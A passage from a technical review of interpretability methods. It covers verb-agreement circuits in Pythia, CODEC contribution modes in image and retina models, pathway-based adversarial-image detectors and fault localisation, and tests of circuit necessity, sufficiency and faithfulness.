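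A group can also be easy to describe without showing how the model computes its answer. Across about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic step, and most names described digits or other visible symbols. These groups still did well on automatic tests of interpretability, which check whether a group's members belong together but not whether the group explains the answer.

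*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes another method, which groups transcoder features by their activations on a set of related prompts. The method has so far been applied only to short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B.

### How an agreement circuit shrinks during training

Neurons are more practical than learned features for studying training, because learned features may require a new autoencoder for each version of the model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* used RelP to follow verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410m. A typical prompt was "The guard near the doctors", which should be followed by "is".

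Pythia-1b learned the task within the first 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but the neurons and attention heads involved continued to change. At each stage, the researchers used RelP to rank neurons at the subject's position. They tested the top neurons by setting them to their mean activations and, separately, by copying in their activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The table gives the smallest number of neurons that produced at least half of the full effect in both tests. It also gives the most important attention head and the smaller of its two effects.

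| Training step | Neurons at the subject | Leading attention head | Head's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 555 | Layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 83 | Layer 15, head 7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | Layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | Layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | Layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | Layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

The smaller models showed the same trend, except for two that had sudden setbacks in training. In one of these, 12 neurons were enough before the setback, but 30 were needed at the end, and none of the original 12 were among them. As the circuit shrank in the other eight models, most of the important neurons stayed the same. The leading head changed in six of the ten models.

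To find out which head a neuron works through, the researchers measured the neuron's effect twice, the second time with one head's input from that position held at its original value:

effect through head h = neuron's effect − neuron's effect with h blocked

In Pythia-1b, many neurons that had influenced the verb through the attention head in layer 15 gradually came to influence it through the one in layer 13 instead.

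The circuit assembled for the final version of Pythia-1b consists of 18 neurons and the attention head in layer 13. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular ones. The head carries this information to the position before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of form. Only three of these eight increase the model's preference for the correct form, while the other five reduce it. Ablating those five increased the preference by 25%.

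Setting the whole circuit to its mean activations removed 78% of the preference for the correct verb. Copying in activations from the opposite sentence produced 83% of the change that swapping the subject would cause. Doing the same to the head and all the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions gave 83% and 88%. But the researchers left out both the first layer, which may create the information about grammatical number, and a weaker route through another head. They also added some candidates by hand before removing three redundant neurons.

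The choice of scoring method probably had little effect on this circuit. RelP and integrated gradients agreed on most of their top 50 neurons, and both ranked all 18 circuit neurons in the top 35. Rankings further down were less stable. Changing RelP to include effects through later MLPs kept 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024.

The circuit also worked on new nouns and verbs, and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. It did much worse when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Copying in the opposite activations then produced only 42% of the full change, perhaps because the last eight neurons are specific to positions directly after a noun phrase.

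## Grouping contributions into recurring patterns

Melander and colleagues calculate how much every channel contributes to every prediction across a large set of images. They then look for groups of channels that repeatedly contribute together, which they call modes. Their method, contribution decomposition (CODEC), doesn't require researchers to choose a behaviour to study in advance, as they must when looking for a circuit for verb agreement, for example.

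The idea of grouping contributions comes from research on vision. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues calculated the contributions of 10,368 hidden units in a model of the retina. For simple stimuli such as uniform flashes, all positions in a channel have the same activation, so they could reduce these contributions to eight, one per channel. For less regular stimuli, they suggested a mathematical decomposition of the contributions but left it to future work.

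### The procedure

CODEC analyses one layer at a time. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the steps are:

1. Take the image's highest logit as the target.
2. Calculate each hidden unit's contribution with integrated gradients, using ten steps. The formula is the same as for conductance.
3. Add up the contributions at all positions in a channel.
4. Set negative totals to 0.
5. Repeat this for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which gives a matrix with one row per channel and one column per image.
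6. Train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the columns.

Using a single target per image keeps the matrix two-dimensional. Computing separate contributions to all 1,000 logits would add a third dimension and make the decomposition intractable.

If c is one column of the matrix, the autoencoder approximates it as

c ≈ Dz

and training minimises the squared error ‖c − Dz‖². Each column of the dictionary D is a mode, a list of channel weights that cannot be negative. The numbers in z are the loadings, which give the amount of each mode in the image. The standard dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels.

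An S-shaped function limits each loading to between 0 and 1, and a threshold then sets any loading below 0.9 to 0, so each mode is practically on or off for a given image. A small penalty on the weights in D favours modes with few channels.

Calculating the contributions for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 took 4.1 hours on one GPU. Training an autoencoder took another three to seven minutes per block.

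### A matrix small enough to solve by hand

The first layer of the example network gives the following matrices for four inputs.

| | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation of a | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation of b | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation of c | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution of a | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution of b | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
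| Contribution of c | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The three activations are always in the ratio 2:2:1, so a single mode (2, 2, 1) reproduces all of them. The contributions need two modes, because those of a and b stop growing at x = 0.5 while c's continues to grow. If loadings can take any value from 0 upwards, one solution is:

- Mode (1, 1, 0), with loadings 0.5, 1, 1 and 1
- Mode (0, 0, 1), with loadings 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2

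The first mode groups the redundant neurons a and b, and the second contains only c. The activations alone show no sign of this division.

The solution is not unique, because the modes (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) also reproduce the contributions exactly. The loadings are 0.25, 0.5, 1/3 and 0 for the first mode and 0, 0, 1/3 and 1 for the second. This solution has five non-zero loadings instead of eight, but six non-zero weights in its modes instead of three. A penalty on loadings would favour it, while a penalty on weights would favour the division into a, b and c. The modes therefore depend partly on the kind of sparsity the autoencoder encourages.

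Dropping negative contributions also loses information. In the second layer at x = 1, leaving out t's contribution of −2 makes the total 5 instead of 3, and no mode can show that t counteracts s.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters too. If a channel contributes 5 at one position and −4 at another, summing first gives 1, while removing the negative values first gives 5. Melander and colleagues describe summing first for ResNet-50, but they separate the signs first for vision transformers and say they treat convolutional networks the same way.

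### Sparser, more varied and more one-sided with depth

Melander and colleagues measured sparsity with the Hoyer index. For n channels, it is

(√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

where L1 is the sum of the absolute values and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 if all channels are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero. Four channels with contributions of 3, 4, 0 and 0 score 0.6.

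In every block analysed, contributions were sparser than activations, and they became sparser with depth. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) had found a similar difference with layer-wise relevance propagation in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*. On their own sparsity index, relevance scored 37 in VGG-16, compared with 7 to 11 for activations.

Some of this difference would arise even if the network had no organisation. If all channels in a wide layer were equally active, multiplying their activations by random, normally distributed gradients would raise the Hoyer index from 0 to about 0.2. Shuffling the real gradients between channels would be a better reference than activations alone.

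The contributions also became more varied with depth. Melander and colleagues averaged the contributions over each class and counted how many principal components, or independent directions of variation, they needed to explain 95% of the variance. This number grew through the network and was higher for contributions than for activations. Later blocks have more channels, and so more room for variation, but that does not explain the difference between contributions and activations in the same block.

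The choice of target may explain part of it. Contributions are usually computed for the logit of the image's own class, such as "panda" for a picture of a panda. Each class therefore has its own gradients, which add variation that activations lack.

Channels' positive and negative contributions were strongly correlated in early blocks, but the correlation weakened with depth. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both signs to remove redundancy between neighbouring parts of an image, as retinal cells do when they respond to the difference between a spot and its surroundings. Map size may also matter, because ResNet-50's maps shrink from 56 × 56 positions to 7 × 7, leaving a late channel fewer positions in which to contribute with both signs.

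### Do modes correspond to classes?

The modes reconstructed the contributions with an average R² of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for modes fitted to activations. A high R² does not show that the modes are meaningful, because with unrestricted loadings, a dictionary with one mode per channel would reconstruct everything perfectly.

A better test is whether the modes correspond to something outside the matrix. For each of the 1,000 classes, Melander and colleagues correlated each mode's loadings over the 50,000 images with a list marking images in that class as 1 and all others as 0. Contribution modes correlated more strongly with their best-matching classes than activation modes did, especially in the middle of the network. They also correlated more strongly than single channels did, so grouping channels revealed class information that was less visible in each channel alone.

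A mode counts as related to a class if its correlation with that class exceeds 0.2. This threshold is well above chance but allows a loose match. Each class has 50 validation images, and a mode that is on for all 50 and for 1,200 others would have a correlation of about 0.2.

The autoencoder is trained without labels, but they enter indirectly through the target, which is the logit of the class the network predicts. For a correctly classified image, this is the labelled class. Contributions in early and middle layers therefore contain information about the network's final prediction that the activations there may not yet contain. This suits a method for explaining predictions, but it gives contribution modes an advantage in the comparison. A target that does not single out a class, such as output entropy, would make the comparison fairer. CODEC supports output entropy as a target, but the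 standard results use the top logit.

Dreyer and colleagues had already grouped neurons' relevance scores in 2023, but they used labels to analyse each class separately. They described each class as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and used each cluster's centre as a prototype. Their method assigns each prediction to its nearest prototype, while CODEC can describe an image as a sum of several modes, and different classes can share a mode.

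The prototypes were tested on held-out images from eight related animal classes, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Across three networks, prototypes based on relevance assigned 56% to 71% of images correctly, compared with 25% to 42% for those based on activations. But removing each prototype's most important neurons affected the class's logit only slightly more with relevance than with activations. In VGG-16, this effect scored 12.2 for relevance and 11.9 for the better activation measure. A description can therefore be much better at separating classes but only slightly better at identifying the neurons the network needs.

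### How stable are the modes?

Changing the random seed hardly affected the results, but dictionary size mattered more. With as many modes as channels, the modes in later blocks were less stable. Using five times as many produced more modes that matched classes, but their sum was no more closely related to the classes, so the additional modes were probably redundant.

These tests mostly measure the stability of a class's modes as a group. Before comparing two autoencoders, Melander and colleagues summed all the modes that correlated above 0.2 with the same class. If one autoencoder split a pattern into three modes and another split it into five, the sums would still agree. The results are therefore stronger evidence for stable class patterns than for any individual mode, and the number of modes is not a count of the network's natural parts.

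### Removing and keeping a mode's channels

To test whether the modes affect predictions, Melander and colleagues selected the mode most correlated with a class and ranked the channels by their weights in that mode. They then either removed the top channels or kept only those, and compared accuracy on the class with accuracy on a randomly chosen other class.

Removing 2% of the channels, selected using the two modes most correlated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, eliminating a class took fewer channel removals with contribution modes than with activation modes. Removing the channels of all dog-related modes from late blocks eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, with little effect on other images.

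With only the selected channels kept, the network classified only the target class accurately. This result is harder to interpret, because a damaged network that labels every image "black widow" would also be right on all black widows and wrong on everything else. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the reduced network labels other images "black widow".

The removals became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7. Melander and colleagues suggest this may reflect a change in how the network represents meaning. But if the blocks are numbered from 0, as in some of their figures, block 7 is also where ResNet-50 doubles its channels from 512 to 1,024 and halves the width and height of its maps. The same percentage would then cover twice as many channels, so the architecture may partly explain the jump.

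Melander and colleagues also fitted the modes, matched them to classes and tested the removals on the same validation set, and they describe no separate split. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", because using the same data to select something and to test it distorts the result. Choosing the best of several thousand modes from 50 images per class probably exaggerates the effects somewhat. It is unlikely to explain them entirely, since removing a few channels severely impaired recognition of one class and spared others, and activation modes had the same advantage from reusing the data. Fitting the modes on half of the images and testing them on the other half would show how much of the effect is due to this reuse.

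The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of the decomposition. The baseline was a mode fitted to activations, so the result favours contributions over activations. A simpler baseline would rank channels by their average contribution to each class, without an autoencoder. For pandas, the best mode had a correlation of 0.6 with this average, so the two are related but would probably select somewhat different channels.

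A channel's contribution does not predict the effect of removing that channel, as neurons a and b show, although Melander and colleagues call contributions a "direct causal measure". The causal evidence comes from the removals, which tested a mode's top channels as a group.

### Mapping modes back to pixels

A contribution map shows which parts of an image affect the output through a mode. For pixel i, the map adds up the gradients of all routes through the mode's main channels and multiplies the sum by the pixel's value:

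map(i) = xᵢ · Σⱼ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Here j runs over all positions in the selected channels. In block 7, two modes related to violins highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes. This suggests that the modes represent parts shared by several classes. But the evidence is a few examples, and Melander and colleagues remove negative values, filter out noise and increase the contrast before displaying a map.

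The method finds modes by integrating gradients, but to save computation it maps them using only the gradients at the image itself. The maps can therefore miss saturated contributions. In the example at x = 1, the mode containing a and b contributes 2, but its map is 0.

### Modes in models of the retina

Researchers can compare the hidden units in a model of the retina with real cells, because they can record from the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells, which send signals to the brain. Hidden units in an image classifier have no known counterparts for such a comparison.

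In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells. Each of the first two layers has eight channels, which they treat as cell types. They compared these channels with 43 intermediate cells that were recorded in other retinas and not used for training. The recorded cells correlated about as well with their best-matching channels as with their best matches among the other recorded cells.

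Researchers have already used contributions in such models to form specific hypotheses. If a regular series of flashes suddenly skips one, some ganglion cells respond strongly when the missing flash was due. Tanaka and colleagues traced this response to three of the eight channels in their model's first layer. A reduced model with only these channels reproduced the response, including how its timing changes with the interval between flashes.

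Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to this type of model under natural scenes. Their target was surprisal, −log₂ P(r), where P(r) is the probability of the ganglion cells' combined response r, so a positive contribution makes the response less probable. They grouped the ganglion cells by the modes active when each cell fired and found three groups, which were the same in both layers.

The modes also helped explain why a ganglion cell responds to different features at different moments. When one mode was active alone, it produced similar sensitivity patterns in several cells. Combinations of modes produced a wider range, from a centre with an opposing surround to stripes and textures. These findings are about the model, and experiments would have to test whether cells in a real retina combine in the same way.

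### Weaker results in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens. Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to the 12-block ViT-B by treating each patch as a position and each number in the patch's representation as a channel. They analysed the residual stream, the MLP neurons and the outputs of the attention heads separately.

Contributions were again sparser than activations, but removing a mode's channels was less effective than in ResNet-50. Removal had the strongest effect in the residual stream and the weakest in attention. This is partly because the residual stream carries information past the MLP and attention layers, so removing an entire layer of either type lowered performance by only about 10%. Summing over patches may also suit transformers less well than convolutional networks, which apply the same filter everywhere.

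In the residual stream and attention, activation modes correlated better with classes than contribution modes did, the opposite of the result in ResNet-50. Yet contribution modes were better for disabling a chosen class. In the later half of the residual stream, removing an activation mode's channels hurt other classes more than the class the mode matched. A close match between a mode and a class is therefore poor evidence that the mode helps the network recognise that class.

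*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this point. In the example network, suppose we add 10(a − b) to the output y. Since a and b are equal for every input, this changes no activation or output. But at x = 1, ablating a now lowers y by 20, whereas before it had no effect. No statistic based only on natural activations and outputs can distinguish the two networks, but the gradient can, because the slope of y with respect to a rises from 0 to 10.

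Guo and colleagues also tested this on autoencoder features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear fit between features and outputs. The fit used only the last position in the prompt, so it predicts no change for features active only at other positions, which may help explain why it did worse than guessing. When they selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others, the features chosen by gradient still had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation.

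Their features come from ordinary autoencoders trained on activations, with gradients used only to choose among them. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) use gradients during training. Their autoencoder still reconstructs activations, but it uses gradients to decide which features to keep for each input. At the same sparsity, its reconstructions preserved the original network's performance better, and its features steered the model more effectively on average.

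## Using class pathways to flag unusual inputs and faults

If images of one class usually take similar pathways through a network, an image that gets the same label by a different pathway is suspect. Researchers mainly use this idea to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Software testers use similar comparisons to judge whether a set of test images is varied enough and to look for the neurons behind wrong predictions.

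### Routing gates of altered images

Wang and colleagues fitted their gates to images and to altered copies of them, then compared the gates layer by layer in VGG-16. In one example, the network labelled an altered picture of a tabby cat "car wheel". In later layers, the altered picture's gates diverged from the original's and resembled those of real car wheels. When the false label was "tiger cat", the altered picture's gates barely diverged from the original's, because the two kinds of cat already had similar pathways.

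Late gates depend partly on the label the network gives, so the more useful clue is a mismatch between layers, where early gates fit one class and late gates fit another.

The detector is a classifier that takes all of an image's gates as input and learns from examples to separate real images from altered ones, rather than comparing the image with a stored class profile. Wang and colleagues trained it on one, five or ten images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, plus an altered copy of each image. With three types of classifier, the AUC (a detection measure explained below) was between 0.88 and 0.92, compared with 0.85 for an earlier method. Even a single training image per class gave 0.88 to 0.91.

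These results cover only targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the false label in advance. The labels were assigned at random, so most had little in common with the true class. Wang and colleagues left out untargeted attacks because these usually lead the network to pick a class similar to the true one, and the gates of similar classes are hard to tell apart.

### What an AUC of 0.9 means

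A detector gives each image a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more altered images but also causes more false alarms. AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random altered image scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

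Two detectors with an AUC of 0.9 can behave very differently. In one, the scores of normal and altered images form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. In the other, 80% of altered images score above every normal image, while the remaining 20% are indistinguishable from normal ones.

| Scores | Altered images caught at 1% false alarms | False alarms when catching 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two bell curves | 30% | 30% |
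| 80% fully separated | 80% | 50% |

False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is altered, the bell-curve detector set to catch 90% of altered images would flag, out of every million images, 900 altered ones and almost 300,000 normal ones.

### Comparing an image with its class path

Qiu and colleagues do compare each image with a class profile. If S is the set of synapses in the image's effective path and C is the merged path of its predicted class, the similarity is

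|S ∩ C| / |S|

Similarity here means the share of the image's path that lies inside the class path. Jaccard similarity would be close to 0 even for normal images, because a class path is far larger than the path of one image.

In LeNet, almost all normal test images had a similarity close to 1, while most altered images scored lower. The test is lenient because a synapse counts as normal if even one training image of the class used it.

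For larger networks, Qiu and colleagues calculate the similarity separately for each layer. In AlexNet, alteration reduced it most in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers end and the fully connected ones begin. They also trace a path from the class with the second-highest score. In an altered image, this is often the true class, so the second path fits its class better than it would in a normal image. The detector combines both clues:

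score = Σ wₗ · (first-class similarity in layer l) − Σ w′ₗ · (second-class similarity in layer l)

The weights w and w′ cannot be negative, and a low score marks an image as suspicious.

Against untargeted attacks, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 for LeNet. On ImageNet, it was mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50, with a low of 0.82 for one attack. A targeted attack on AlexNet was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.94, perhaps because forcing a particular label requires a larger change to the image. The method also detected meaningless images that AlexNet nevertheless classified, with an AUC of 0.91.

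Qiu and colleagues fitted the detector's weights on 10% of the altered images and tested it on the rest, so its training data included examples of each attack. In a separate experiment, it worked well on types of attack missing from its training data. The detector's simple weighted sum beat the best gate-based classifier on most attacks.

Tracing every image is slow. Gan and colleagues found that a software version of the detector added 15 times the normal running time for AlexNet and 51 times for ResNet-50. They reduced the added time to as little as 2% with specialised hardware and methods of choosing neurons that need less computation. One such method selects the largest activations in each layer while the network runs, without tracing backwards from the answer.

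### Attackers who know about the detector

Wang et al. and Qiu et al. tested their detectors against standard attacks, which are designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both. Gan et al. say that their version also withstands attacks designed with full knowledge of it, but such claims by a detector's designers have often turned out to be wrong.

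Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Suppose a detector handles every change up to size ε, meaning that the system either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly. We could then build a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2:

1. If the detector accepts an image, use the label the system gives it.
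2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within a distance of ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The label is also correct, because any image the search can find is at most ε from the original. The search would take far too long in practice, but Tramèr argues that the main obstacle to robust classifiers seems to be a lack of data rather than computing time. A detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built therefore deserves suspicion.

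The results of 12 out of 14 published detectors implied that a classifier could be more robust to attacks than the best existing one. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attacks against which the best existing classifier reached only 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors completely.

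Tramèr did not examine the gate or effective-path detectors. One of the 14 detectors Tramèr did examine uses attributions, and it is one of the two whose claims were not suspiciously strong. A single AUC cannot settle the question for the pathway detectors, because it gives no useful limit on the errors at any given threshold. The results show that these detectors can detect several known attacks, which is much weaker than showing that they are secure.

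### Measuring how many paths a test set uses

Programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because untested code may contain errors. The simplest equivalent for networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. A few inputs can bring it to 100%, so it is a poor measure of how thorough a test is.

Xie and colleagues replace it with neuron path coverage. They start from the merged paths described earlier, one for each cluster of training images within a class. For every test image, they calculate the Jaccard similarity between its path and each merged path of its predicted class, layer by layer. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and count how many bins the test set reaches:

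coverage = bins reached / (classes × clusters per class × layers × bins per layer)

With ten classes, four clusters, five layers and 200 bins for each combination, there are 40,000 bins. One image reaches 4 × 5 = 20 of them, so 1,000 images can cover at most half. Coverage figures can therefore be compared only between test sets of similar size.

Images whose paths fit their class badly raise path coverage, as do those whose paths fit well, so an image that a detector would reject can be valuable to a tester. When Xie and colleagues replaced up to 10% of the images in a test set with misclassified or adversarial ones, path coverage usually rose, and more consistently than older measures did.

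Coverage also tended to be higher when a test set's predictions were spread more evenly over the classes. Across four networks, the correlation averaged 0.61 for sets of 100 images and 0.87 for sets of 500. Plain neuron coverage had a correlation of 0 for the larger sets. However, the formula partly guarantees the positive correlation. If a network gives every image the same label, the test set can reach only the bins of that class, which are a tenth of the total when there are ten classes.

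A second version of the measure compares activation values along the merged path instead of which neurons belong to it. This version generally correlated less strongly with the spread of predictions, probably because small differences in activation can raise coverage even when every prediction is the same.

### Looking for faulty pathways

When a program fails some of its tests, programmers can look for lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) apply this idea to pathways. They use relevance propagation to find the critical neurons in each layer, give each a suspiciousness score, and join the most suspicious ones into a path.

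Suppose a network makes W wrong and R right predictions, and a neuron is active for w of the wrong ones and r of the right ones. Three scores from software debugging are:

- Tarantula: (w/W) / (w/W + r/R)
- Ochiai: w / √(W(w + r))
- Barinel: w / (w + r)

The scores can disagree about which neuron is most suspicious. In this example, the network makes 100 wrong and 900 right predictions.

| Neuron is active for | Tarantula | Ochiai | Barinel |
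| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 wrong, 90 right | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 10 wrong, 0 right | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |

Ochiai favours the neuron involved in most of the errors, while the other two favour the neuron that is active only during errors.

To test a suspicious path, Hashemifar and colleagues altered correctly classified images so that they activated its neurons more strongly. They used six small networks, three for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10. With Tarantula, the networks misclassified 48% to 79% of the altered images, depending on the network and the number of neurons selected.

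The main result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, an earlier method that scores neurons individually. Each figure uses the score that worked best for that method. The table gives the averages for all three.

| Score | Path method | DeepFault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tarantula | 97% | 34% |
| Ochiai | 61% | 90% |
| Barinel | 51% | 34% |

The choice of score matters far more than the difference between the two headline figures.

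The rate appears to be the share of misclassified images that activated the suspicious path, since it is much higher than the share of images the network misclassified. But 96.9% of all the altered images activated the path, including those the network still classified correctly. The high rate therefore shows that the alterations activated the chosen neurons, but it is not evidence that activating them causes errors.

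The misclassifications are better evidence, because the path method's images caused errors more often than DeepFault's did in most settings. However, its digit images were also 1.4 to 2 times as far from the originals as DeepFault's were, and larger changes are more likely to cause errors whichever neurons they target.

None of the networks had a fault in a known location, so the experiments cannot show whether the method finds the right neurons. A more direct test would be to deliberately damage the weights of a few neurons and check whether the method identifies them.

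### Can a pathway detect without explaining?

A detector needs pathways that differ between normal and altered images, but those pathways don't have to show how the network made its decision. In the example network, comparing the backward traces at θ = 0.9 would distinguish x = 0.25 from x = 1, even though the trace at x = 1 omits c, which contributes to the output.

The same applies to gates. If fitting them selects originally silent neurons, and does so differently for normal and altered images, the fitting could help a detector while making the pathway a worse explanation.

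Some of the information may be available without pathways. In AlexNet, tracing only the last three layers worked as well as tracing the whole network for detecting nearly every type of attack. These layers are close to the class scores, and the second-class clue depends directly on how those scores rank the classes. Comparing the detector with one that uses only the class scores would show how much the pathways add.

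Gan and colleagues' faster variant also gives a reason for caution, because it selects neurons by activation. Activations can carry enough information about an image to help detect an attack even when they are a poor guide to the neurons' effects.

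## Checking that the neurons found do what is claimed

A detector can work even if the pathways it uses don't explain the network's behaviour. The stronger claim that certain neurons produce a behaviour needs experiments on those neurons. The table lists the main tests.

| Test | Experiment | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Remove the set | The network needs it |
| Sufficiency | Remove everything else | The set can do the task alone |
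| Minimality | Remove parts of the set | It has no superfluous members |
| Specificity | Remove the set and measure other classes or tasks | It serves this behaviour in particular |
| Random comparison | Repeat with random sets of the same size, type and layers | The choice of neurons matters as well as their number |
| Held-out inputs | Repeat on inputs that played no part in the search | The result holds beyond the original examples |
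| Stability | Repeat the search with other seeds, baselines and prompts | The set doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice |

A set of neurons can pass one test and fail another. In the example network, removing c and u lowers the output y from 3 to 2, so the set is necessary for the full output, but alone it produces only 1. Neurons a, c, s and u produce the full 3 on their own, although neuron a is unnecessary.

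### Necessity

Removing any large group of neurons does some damage, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore subtracts the damage from removing a random set:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

Suppose the full model scores 90%, but scores 81% when a random set of units is removed and 36% when the circuit is removed. The necessity is then (81 − 36)/90 = 0.5. The random set comes from outside the circuit and has the same number of units of each type. A stricter control would also match their layers, because the circuits in this study were mostly in later layers and the damage may depend on depth.

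The researchers extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, once using whole attention heads and feedforward blocks and once using single neurons. They used 1,000 prompts per task and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Most circuits were clearly necessary, but removing the Boolean logic circuits or the neuron circuit for the two-names task left accuracy unchanged. The two-names result is probably because that task relies mainly on attention heads.

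The result also depends on where the random sets come from. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested four circuits that other researchers had found by hand in small language models. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. But when the random sets could include the circuit's own connections, this difference was no longer clear for one of the four, the "docstring" circuit, which completes variable names in Python documentation.

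### Sufficiency and faithfulness

Sufficiency tests usually report faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the target, N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A score of 1, or 100%, means that the circuit matches the full network.

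The score depends heavily on the replacement values. The table shows the faithfulness of two circuits in the example network at x = 1.

| Replacement value | Circuit c, u | Circuit a, c, s, u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 100% |
| Mean activation | 50% | 150% |
| Activation at x = 0.5 | 100% | 300% |

With replacement values from x = 0.5, a and b are already at their maximum, so c and u account for all of the remaining rise in y. With zeros, c and u account for only one of the 3 units. Both scores for this circuit are correct, but they measure its contribution against different baselines.

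The same thing happens in real models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted circuits for copying a repeated sequence of words in five Pythia models. In the four larger models, the circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy when the removed connections took their values from an altered prompt. When those values were set to zero instead, accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models.

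*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examined the well-known circuit for the two-names task in GPT-2, which had a published faithfulness of 87%. The researchers varied whether they replaced heads or connections, whether the replacements were means or values from another prompt, and whether they treated word positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Seven earlier circuit studies had used seven different combinations of such choices.

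The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the model's gap between the right and wrong logits is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Dividing the average gaps gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 138%. For the two-names circuit, averaging percentages also gave much higher scores, and on a few prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but fail to match it on many individual prompts.

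The result also depends on whether the test keeps only the circuit's connections or every outgoing connection of its components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested the connections that its circuits shared across all conditions. Keeping only these connections gave an accuracy of 12% to 62%, depending on the model. Keeping all outgoing connections of the same components gave 51% to 99%, so the more lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

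Comparing a circuit with random ones helps to interpret its score. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete routes between input and output. The two-names circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which makes GPT-2 give a war an end date later than its start, were both more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that each of its 75 circuits beat 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This test is easier to pass, because the random connections don't have to form complete routes.

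### Minimality

Shi and colleagues tested for superfluous connections by comparing each connection in the circuit with ones added at random. They added a random route to the circuit, removed one of the route's connections and recorded the change in performance. Removing a connection from the original circuit has to change performance more than removing a random one does in 90% of cases. If the test shows that any connection fails to meet this threshold, the circuit isn't minimal.

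The greater-than and two-names circuits both failed. About half of the connections in the first and 20% of those in the second could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also ran two strict tests of whether a circuit performs the whole task. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often. In the independence test, the model's performance with the circuit removed should be unrelated to the full model's performance.

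| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two circuits built into the weights by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
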